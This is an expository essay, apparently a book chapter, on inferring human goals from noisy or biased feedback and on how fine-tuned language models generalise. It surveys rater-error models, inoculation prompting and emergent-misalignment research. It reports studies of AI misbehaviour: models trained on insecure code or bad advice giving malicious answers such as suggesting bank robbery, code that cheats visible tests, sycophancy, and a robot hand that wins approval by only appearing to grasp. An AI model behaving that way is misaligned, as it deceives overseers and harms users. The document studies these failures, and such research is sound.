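The Bradley–Terry formula is already a simple model of how raters err. With an extra parameter β for how reliable they are, it becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

and the version given earlier has β = 1. At that setting, raters choose the better answer 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1 and 99% when it is ahead by 4.4. Mistakes are common when two answers are about equally good and rare when one is much better.

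Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, make the same assumption about actions and call it noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the assumption explains human behaviour fairly well on various datasets. But it fails when people keep making the same mistake, because the method treats the mistake as a preference.

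If raters choose a flattering falsehood over the truth nine times in ten, the formula scores the falsehood 2.2 higher. A developer who distrusts the raters might lower β to 0.5, but that raises the falsehood's lead to 4.4, because under the formula a less reliable rater would choose it that often only if its advantage were larger. Every other gap doubles too, so the ranking stays the same.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes having too little data from using a model of the wrong form. He imagines inferring what shoppers like from the drinks they buy, without a record of the weather. The model may attribute the demand for cold drinks to something else that coincided with warm days. It can predict purchases well on similar data and still be wrong about what shoppers like, and the error shows only when conditions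 change. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing the essay, expected any hand-built model of human biases to be incomplete, but still better than assuming that people choose optimally.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the harm done by people's biases with the harm done by a wrong assumption about those biases. In one example, a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is beyond that range. A noisily rational person would take that route only if the two rewards were worth about the same, so a method that assumes noisy rationality overvalues the nearby one. Across their simulations, wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. Some biases even made it easier to infer what the person wanted, as long as the method assumed the correct bias.

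### Estimating how each rater errs

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had in mind medical records, where different clinicians may write down different things about the same patient. The method gives each rater a table with the probability of each recorded answer for each true answer, so it can represent someone who approves nearly everything as well as someone who is careless. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each rater departs from that guess. It then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

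In a simplified case, the agreement rates are enough to find the error rates directly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each mark the same large set of answers as accurate or inaccurate. Each is right at a fixed rate, whatever the truth is, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q, their agreement rate a satisfies

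2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the answers, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for Ana. So Ana is right 90% of the time, and the same equations give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

Now suppose Ana marks an answer as accurate and the other two mark it as inaccurate. Ana's mark counts 9 to 1 in favour, Ben's 4 to 1 against and Cleo's 1.5 to 1 against. If accurate and inaccurate answers are equally common, the odds are 9 to 6 that Ana is right, so the method overrules the majority.

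The equations have a second solution, because 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. In that solution Ana is right 10% of the time, Ben 20% and Cleo 40%, and every true answer is reversed. The marks alone don't rule this out, and people reject it because they expect raters to do better than chance.

The method also relies on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose three raters all have the weakness from the earlier worked example, where their accuracy falls from 90% to 10% on the 5% of pairs with a flattering falsehood. Any two of them agree 82% of the time on both kinds of pair, so the method estimates that each is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 86%. On 73% of the flattering pairs all three choose the falsehood, and the method then gives odds of 729 to 1 that they are right. Adding more raters with the same weakness would raise the odds it gives to wrong answers like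 these.

### What raters could know, and what they believed

Developers who know where raters are weak can build that knowledge into the formula. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a paper from a machine-learning workshop on models of human feedback, proposes adjusting Bradley–Terry for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preferences. A simple way would be to give each comparison its own β, high where raters can check the answers and near zero where they can't. When β is zero, the formula predicts an even split whatever the scores are, so the comparison has no effect on them. The model would then learn how much accuracy matters from the comparisons that raters could check. The paper reports that, in a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, its adjustment produced preference models that gave factuality more weight than those produced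 by existing methods.

A mistaken judgement can still contain information about what the rater wants, and a method that ignores the judgement loses that information. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. Their example is the simulated robot hand that won approval by appearing to grasp a ball. If developers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward real grasps from then on.

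Their model describes behaviour by its features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. A person attaches a worth R to each feature. The true value of a stretch of behaviour ξ is the sum of these worths, weighted by how far each feature λ is present:

G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ) R

The rater sees only an observation o, such as a video, and believes that the features are present to degrees ε(o). The feedback is therefore

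G_O(o) = Σ ε(o) R

Developers who know ε can solve the second equation for R, then use the first to score what really happened. Suppose a rater cares only about grasping and gives the misleading video 5 points because it seems to show a full grasp. A full grasp then scores 5, but placing the hand in front of the ball scores 0 because the hand grasped nothing. An ordinary reward model trained on the same feedback would give that video 5.

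Some ambiguity may remain. If the rater also likes smooth movement and believes that every grasp in the videos was smooth, developers can learn from the feedback only how much the rater values grasping and smoothness together. They can't tell what a jerky grasp is worth, which matters if the robot can make one. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough across observations to span, in the linear-algebra sense, every combination of features possible in the environment.

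So far this is only theory, and it assumes that developers know everything about the feedback process except the worths. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use. They show that a less exact belief model would be enough if it could represent everything the true one can, and they suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. This would use the knowledge of human error that Wentworth hoped the learner would not use. A human simulator has much the same knowledge but would use it to answer as the raters do, whereas these developers want to use it to work out what the raters meant.

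### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

A more ambitious method would infer people's goals and their errors together, from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). Even an observer who can predict every action cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner produces exactly that behaviour.

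Three different accounts of what raters want and how they err can predict the same choices. Raters who choose flattering falsehoods may want the truth but fall for flattery, or they may prefer flattery in those cases and be choosing what they want. They may even want the worst answer every time and usually fail to pick it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. Two of the simplest accounts of any behaviour are that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, and that the person wants to do exactly what they do. These accounts contain hardly anything beyond the information needed to reproduce the behaviour, which any account must contain. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged, much as Ana, Ben and Cleo's marks fit a second solution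 with every answer reversed, and it adds almost nothing to the description.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For instance, it has to explain why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is longer but don't prove it, and the length of any account depends on the programming language it is written in.

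In the earlier worked example, the best-fitting hypothesis was that raters want the better answer but choose the worse one on flattering pairs. The hypothesis that they want flattery on those pairs predicts the same choices and takes about as many bits to describe. A learner can therefore discover the whole pattern and still have no evidence about which part is the goal and which is the mistake.

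To tell raters' goals from their errors, the learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. They note that people constantly judge one another's irrationality and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. A developer also makes one by trusting the answers raters give after a day of research over those they give after ten minutes. For a narrow goal such as working code, the assumptions can be modest because developers can run the code. The learner would have to rely on them much more to infer human values as a whole.

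Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, set this problem aside by assuming that the data would identify the right goal if the model of human behaviour were correct. They ask how much less accurate the inferred goal becomes when that model is slightly wrong.

Their first result is discouraging. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, yet whose goal the method infers with more than half the largest possible squared error. The construction changes the person's behaviour only around the exact actions in the dataset, which real biases are unlikely to do. In one example, it multiplies the probability of actions in a narrow interval around the recorded one by a billion, but only for people with one extreme goal.

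Their second result limits the error under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Writing θ* for the true goal and θ̃ for the inferred one, they show that on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model of people then halves the limit on the error in the goal.

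Hong and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds and a lunar-landing game. They first simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, then recorded ten real people playing the lunar-landing game. These players often misjudged gravity and crashed. The researchers trained an imitator on their play and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitator, the error in the inferred goal fell, with no sudden failures. But the goal in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which is much easier to infer than what makes an answer good. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates the smoothness condition.

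The averaging can make a serious bias look small. In the worked example, the raters depart from a model with only random errors, but they do so on just 5% of pairs, so the average divergence is a twentieth of the divergence on those pairs. Hong and colleagues also warn that some environments greatly amplify small errors in an inferred reward, so their bound applies to the error in the reward and not to the performance of a system trained on it. Training a model to maximise the inferred reward is likely to find cases where small errors are amplified.

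### Describing the flaw in words

Developers of language models can also write an assumption about the errors into the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique, in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. During fine-tuning, both teams add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it when they use the model.

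Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. They then tested it with a neutral prompt that asked for concise answers. If the training prompt had said that the model always responds in Spanish, 75% of its test answers were in capitalised English. If the training prompt had said that it always writes in capitals, 96% were in ordinary Spanish. With neither instruction in the training prompt, at most 2% of its answers were of either kind. The 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt did not ask for concise answers.

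Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In a related test, they taught the model that a character called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then worked as an inoculation when they trained the model on German answers, but not for a model that had never learned about Alice.

Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for how much a trait changes in ordinary use:

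change = k × (level that training rewards − level the model already shows when told)

Suppose training rewards agreeing with mistaken users 90% of the time. Before training, a model normally agrees with them 10% of the time, but it does so 80% of the time when an instruction tells it to. If k is 1, training with the instruction raises its normal rate to 20%, while training without the instruction raises it to 90%. In a test on eight traits, k was consistently close to 1. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect on the starting model.

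Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on code solutions that all cheated by returning the output that one visible test expected. With two of their four instructions, the trained model still solved more problems properly than it had before training. In a sycophancy experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective.

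The method can also prevent a model from learning part of the goal. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach empathy while inoculating against playfulness, the model learned neither, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Inoculation requires developers to know the flaw in advance. It also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request.

The unwanted behaviour may remain in the model and reappear under other prompts. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost completely prevented this misbehaviour under ordinary prompts. But the prompt "You write secure code" could still trigger it, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that other harmless prompts could too.

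In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training prompt with a description of who will evaluate the answer, instead of asking for the bad behaviour. At deployment, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers written from four slanted viewpoints, with each answer's viewpoint as the label in its prompt. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had not seen in training.

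An automated grader rated 64.8% of the labelled model's answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result rules out that any extra text would have helped. But the original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels reversed a little under half of the drop caused by that training. The original model also refused more often, in 8.7% of answers compared with 0.5%. Harris and colleagues treat the results as indicative only, because the grader came from the same model family as the system that wrote the training answers.

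In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and s points for agreeing with it, with s between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. A label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. At deployment the label was 0%, meaning the evaluator couldn't be swayed. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. In three of the nine runs, however, the model stayed as sycophantic as the original.

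The reward rule helps explain why the unlabelled model hardly changed. If s was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. With the label, the model could learn that correcting earned more points whenever s was below 1. So about half the training examples with wrong answers already rewarded honesty, and the labels let the model identify them.

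### Whether the process must stay hidden

Wentworth expected that a learner able to work out the data-collection process would follow that process instead of the goal. In Harris and colleagues' experiments, the learner received a description of the process with every example, and it usually ended up closer to the goal than a learner that received no description. Knowing about the process is therefore not enough to make a model follow it. Hiding the process matters most when developers train a model only to match the judgements and have no way to ask it for anything else.

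In the earlier arithmetic, labelling the flattering pairs would make the raters' bias easier to describe, which would narrow or close the window. But developers no longer need the window if the model has learned to associate the bias with the label, because they can change the label and get the goal without the bias. How well this works depends on how strongly training makes the model associate the two. This approach failed in a third of the sycophancy runs, and unrelated prompts could bring the unwanted behaviour back in inoculated models.

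The experiments used flaws that the researchers already knew about, most of them planted, while Wentworth worries most about flaws that nobody has noticed. Developers can't label unnoticed flaws individually. They could use a general label such as "UNBIASED" or a description of an ideal evaluator, but the model would have to interpret it based mostly on pretraining. If the model's concept of an ideal evaluator includes a mistake that most people make, the label will bring out that mistake too.

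## How little data picks out a concept, and which concept it picks

In the worked example, the goal overtook the length cue after about 210 comparisons, a number that depended on invented description lengths. Fine-tuning experiments can't measure the real description lengths, but they show how much a pretrained model's behaviour changes after a given amount of data and whether the change carries over to inputs unlike the training examples.

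If it carries over, the model has probably used some general concept, though not necessarily the intended one.

### Raters who supplied no data

InstructGPT was the OpenAI model that made RLHF standard practice for chat assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. For each of roughly 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking gives between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model had at least about 200,000 comparisons to learn from, even though few people supplied them.

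The researchers wanted to know whether the reward model had learned only these contractors' tastes. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on the rankings of four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those in the training groups. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even 72.4% was close to the most anyone could expect. OpenAI also hired new raters through the same companies, without a screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did.

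Individual raters' quirks therefore mattered little, but a mistake that all raters make would carry over to new raters just as well as the goal does.

InstructGPT may have learned one such shared habit. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, the model had picked up part of the data-collection process, and raters who followed the same instructions would not have corrected the hedging.

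There is less evidence about other languages. More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. The researchers gave only a few examples, with prompts chosen to illustrate this behaviour, and didn't measure how often it occurred. They noted that the model often replied in English even when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so fine-tuning mostly made an existing ability easier to use.

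InstructGPT seems to have generalised the concept "do what the user asks", even to harmful requests. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, the researchers told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they really wanted from the model. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

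### A thousand examples

A year later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used far less data, fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote or lightly edited the rest. In 43% of comparisons on 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, they did so in 65%. The 1,000 examples included no dialogues, but the model could still hold a conversation, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

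Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which format and style to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

LIMA's thousand examples contain more information than a thousand comparisons between answers would. They came to about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a comparison between two answers provides at most one bit. The examples were also unusually clean. The researchers had filtered the Stack Exchange answers by score, length and style, and in a separate test a smaller model scored half a point lower on a six-point scale when trained on unfiltered answers instead of filtered ones. LIMA is therefore evidence that a model needs little data if the data is good, but it provides little evidence about data with systematic errors.

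*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school maths problems. The maths-trained model solved far more of the problems. But the LIMA-trained model won more head-to-head comparisons of their answers, even though many of its own were wrong, because its training had taught it what a good answer looks like.

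### Rewards with no information

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In 2025 Shao and colleagues replaced the check with random points, which removed the information from the training signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checking, reports the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. Some kinds of wrong reward also helped.

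Random points gave the learner nothing to predict, so the improvement must have come from the model, the training algorithm or the test. Models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition exam.

One explanation is that the algorithm favours what the model already tends to do. It generates several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards these changes should roughly cancel out, but the algorithm also limits, or clips, how far one update can change an answer's probability, and this may create a bias towards the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on maths.

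Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and it correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the model.

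The team then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Part of the original improvement also came from formatting. Qwen's base model does much worse when prompted in a chat format it never learned, and much of the apparent gain only restored the score it already had without that format.

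The dispute isn't settled. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that random rewards push Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that contamination has turned up only in test problems and that the training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. This is a weak objection to the contamination account, which requires only that the test problems leaked. A stronger objection is that some models outside the Qwen family also respond to random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a request to solve a maths problem came before the string.

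In all these accounts, training can bring out something a model already had, even when the training data contains no information about what the developers want. A jump in performance after a little fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the data identified the goal. To show that the data did, researchers also have to train on random or shuffled labels and test on problems the model hasn't seen.

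### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues came across a much more worrying case in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions a survey showing that experts had not expected it.

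Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each field, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not, so neither the questions nor the extra training caused this. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

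The rate of misaligned answers varies with the training data and the test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions from outside their training topics, eight times each. Answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found rates between about 17% and 35% across its models and topics, and hardly any misaligned answers after training on good advice.

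Written answers contain a lot of information, and those from a model told to be wrong might also contain traces of that instruction. To check this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which provides only a score for each answer, and rewarded o3-mini for being inaccurate. It too became misaligned in many of the fields, and the reasoning it wrote before answering sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

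They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features, each tied to a direction in that activity. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the thousand that had become most active after fine-tuning. They then strengthened these one at a time in the original GPT-4o and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misbehaviour. Weakening those ten in the misaligned models made the models behave better. The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

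### Why the broad lesson is easier

Wang and colleagues explain the spread as a side effect of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what all sorts of characters would say, including malicious ones. The fine-tuning data contain only bad car advice. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of that advice, but it also makes the character's other habits more likely.

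Two hypotheses fit a set of bad medical answers. The broad one predicts bad answers everywhere, and the narrow one predicts bad answers on medicine and good ones elsewhere. Both predict every training example equally well, so the broad one, which is shorter to describe, has the lower total description length whether there are 6,000 medical examples or 6 million.

Examples from outside medicine would quickly distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the exception in the narrow hypothesis takes 30 bits to describe, and each hypothesis gives a 90% chance to the kind of answer it predicts. A good answer about cars then takes 3.322 bits to encode under the broad hypothesis and 0.152 under the narrow one. Over ten such answers the difference is 31.7 bits, which is enough to put the narrow hypothesis ahead.

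Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to one task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a reason. It identifies a small set of internal directions associated with personas in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, and argues from interventions with matched random controls that the fine-tuning works through them.

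This supports the first half of Wentworth's argument, because pretraining had already given the model a concept with a lot of moral content, and a few thousand narrow examples were enough to activate it. It also shows how the second half can fail with no human rater involved. The data fitted a concept nobody had intended, and pretraining had made that concept the easy one to learn.

Real training data is rarely all wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in coding it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the answers were incorrect. Those errors were deliberate, and with ordinary human-written data the researchers saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the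 original model was already slightly misaligned. Honest mistakes by raters may therefore be much less dangerous than these percentages suggest.

### Doubts about an evil persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. They took 822 prompts from public chatbot conversations and measured each one's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they prompted a model to be evil instead of fine-tuning it.

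Changing only the format of training examples, from advice to code or the reverse, also reduced misalignment, by 52.5% on average. The internal direction for misbehaviour in the model trained on medical advice was similar to the one in the model trained on financial advice (0.77, where 1 means identical), but had almost no similarity to the one in the model trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misbehaviour.

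Prompts close to the advice datasets also tended to be open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers. This wasn't so for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern. Li and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a single switch turns a model evil, although the misbehaviour still spreads to many prompts unrelated to the training topic.

The misbehaviour also takes different forms. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. They also warn that the usual tests depend heavily on a small set of questions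 and can score a loss of ability as misalignment.

Some of the measured effect may have little to do with malice. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes training models on odd but harmless preferences. After training on unusual aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, and a dataset of scatological preferences gave 4.5%. An earlier study had reported 4.0% for deliberately insecure code. Rates this low are poor evidence on their own that a model has learned anything about harm. Training on bad medical or financial advice gives rates several times higher, which odd training data can't explain.

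Wang and colleagues needed little more than a hundred examples of secure code to restore the model trained on insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also saw rapid recovery in its own models, but traced most of it to a surface cue, the length of the answers, rather than a return to good values. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

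### Reward models on unfamiliar questions

Most of the harmful datasets were wrong on purpose, but Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied what a reward model learns from mostly correct labels. They wanted it to learn how well an answer follows the instruction. They fine-tuned LLaMA-30B on one type of question, usually with 650 examples, and tested it on another, across 69 such pairings.

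Many of the results looked excellent. For example, a reward model trained only on Python problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. The researchers then tested cases where the answer that follows the instruction differs from what people would typically write. The table shows five of these cases. Guessing would score 50%, and the last column gives the model's score when it was trained on examples like those in the test.

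| Training questions | What the test requires | Correct | Correct after direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern puzzles | Resisting sycophancy | 94% | 97% |
| Python code | Rejecting common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Maths | Obeying despite a bribe | 46% | 92% |
| Python code | Giving a wrong answer on request | 42% | 95% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoiding typical human errors of logic | 13% | 100% |

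The bribe resembles Christiano's $100 offer, except that the money goes to whoever writes the answer, not whoever labels it. One instruction forbids a reply in capitals but mentions that such a reply would earn $100. A reward model that favours the capitals is favouring what a person in ordinary text might do, not predicting its raters, who had no money at stake. At 46%, though, the maths-trained model was close to guessing and had no clear preference for the bribe. The 13% on errors of logic is a much clearer failure, because the model consistently favoured the mistake that people tend to make.

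Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models tended to favour whichever answer the original language model considered more probable. Across the tests, a typical reward model chose the more probable answer 70% of the time and the correct answer, the one that followed the instruction, 66% of the time. The researchers suspected that a model more readily picks up features that are common in pretraining data, but they considered their evidence for this weak.

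If they are right, it weakens Wentworth's hope that pretraining will make the goal easy to find. A concept can stand out because it is common in human writing, and helpful, agreeable, fallible writers are very common there. LLaMA-30B is weak by today's standards, but larger models in these experiments did better only on ordinary changes of topic. On average, they did no better on the tests designed to expose their mistakes.

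The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. The reward model in the first row, trained on pattern puzzles, resisted sycophancy 94% of the time, while one trained on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions did so about 42% of the time on the same test. For most pairings, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test topic completely changed how the model generalised. This fits the arithmetic for the medical answers, where ten informative examples were more useful than millions of uninformative ones.

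One surface cue, answer length, was much harder to remove. The better answer was always the shorter one in one training set and the longer one in the matching test. The reward model kept choosing short answers even after the researchers replaced 10% of the training set with examples in which the longer answer was better. It fitted the training set almost perfectly, so it may have memorised the exceptions.

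A method that doesn't retrain the network worked better. It averages the model's internal activity over good answers and over bad ones, and uses the difference between the averages to judge new answers. On the length test, ordinary fine-tuning got almost everything wrong, while this method got about 60% right. That removed the preference for short answers, but the method was only slightly better than guessing at identifying the good answer.

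## Whether models copy the mistakes in their labels

Clymer and colleagues trained their reward models on mostly correct labels, so the failures they found don't show whether a model copies its judges' mistakes. To test that, researchers need some wrong labels and need to know the right answers. The easiest way to get both is to take a dataset with reliable labels and make some of them wrong.

### Why random errors cancel out

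Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, did this with standard image collections. Simplicia's point about wrongly labelled digits relies on their result. They added up to 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled handwritten digit. At that maximum, a convolutional network (a type designed for images) still recognised 91% of new digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

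This works because the correct label is still the most common one. Suppose there are 101 pictures of a 3, one labelled correctly and 100 labelled at random. About ten of the random labels will also be 3, so 3 appears about 11 times and each other digit appears about ten times. A network that predicts these labels as well as possible gives 3 a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%. It is barely more certain than a blind guess, but its top answer is right, and accuracy depends only on that.

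During training, random labels push the network's parameters in many directions, and these pushes roughly cancel within a batch, while the pushes from correct labels add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made the network more robust to this noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as they added noise. With ordinary batches, the network needed more correct labels as the noise increased. It took about 2,000 to reach 90% accuracy when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

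They then made the noise uneven, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one. At that point the labels no longer identify the right digit. If the wrong digit is more common than the right one, it is the best prediction of the labels, and more data only makes the network more confident in it.

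This limit matters more for human comparisons than for digits. With ten classes, the wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives, so the right label can be the most common with 11% of the total. A rater comparing two answers has only one wrong option, so raters have to pick the better answer more than half the time in every kind of case that a model can recognise. On the flattering pairs in the earlier example, they pick it only 10% of the time.

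The noise in these experiments was also simpler than human error. A wrong label could depend on which digit the picture showed, but on nothing else in the picture. Human raters make mistakes because of what a particular answer looks like, so their mistakes contain much more that a model could learn to copy.

### A weak model as the judge

Small language models, like people, make mistakes that depend on the item being judged. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used small models as stand-ins for human judges and asked what a much larger model would learn from them. They cited Wentworth's essay for the idea that networks form concepts that are easy to draw out.

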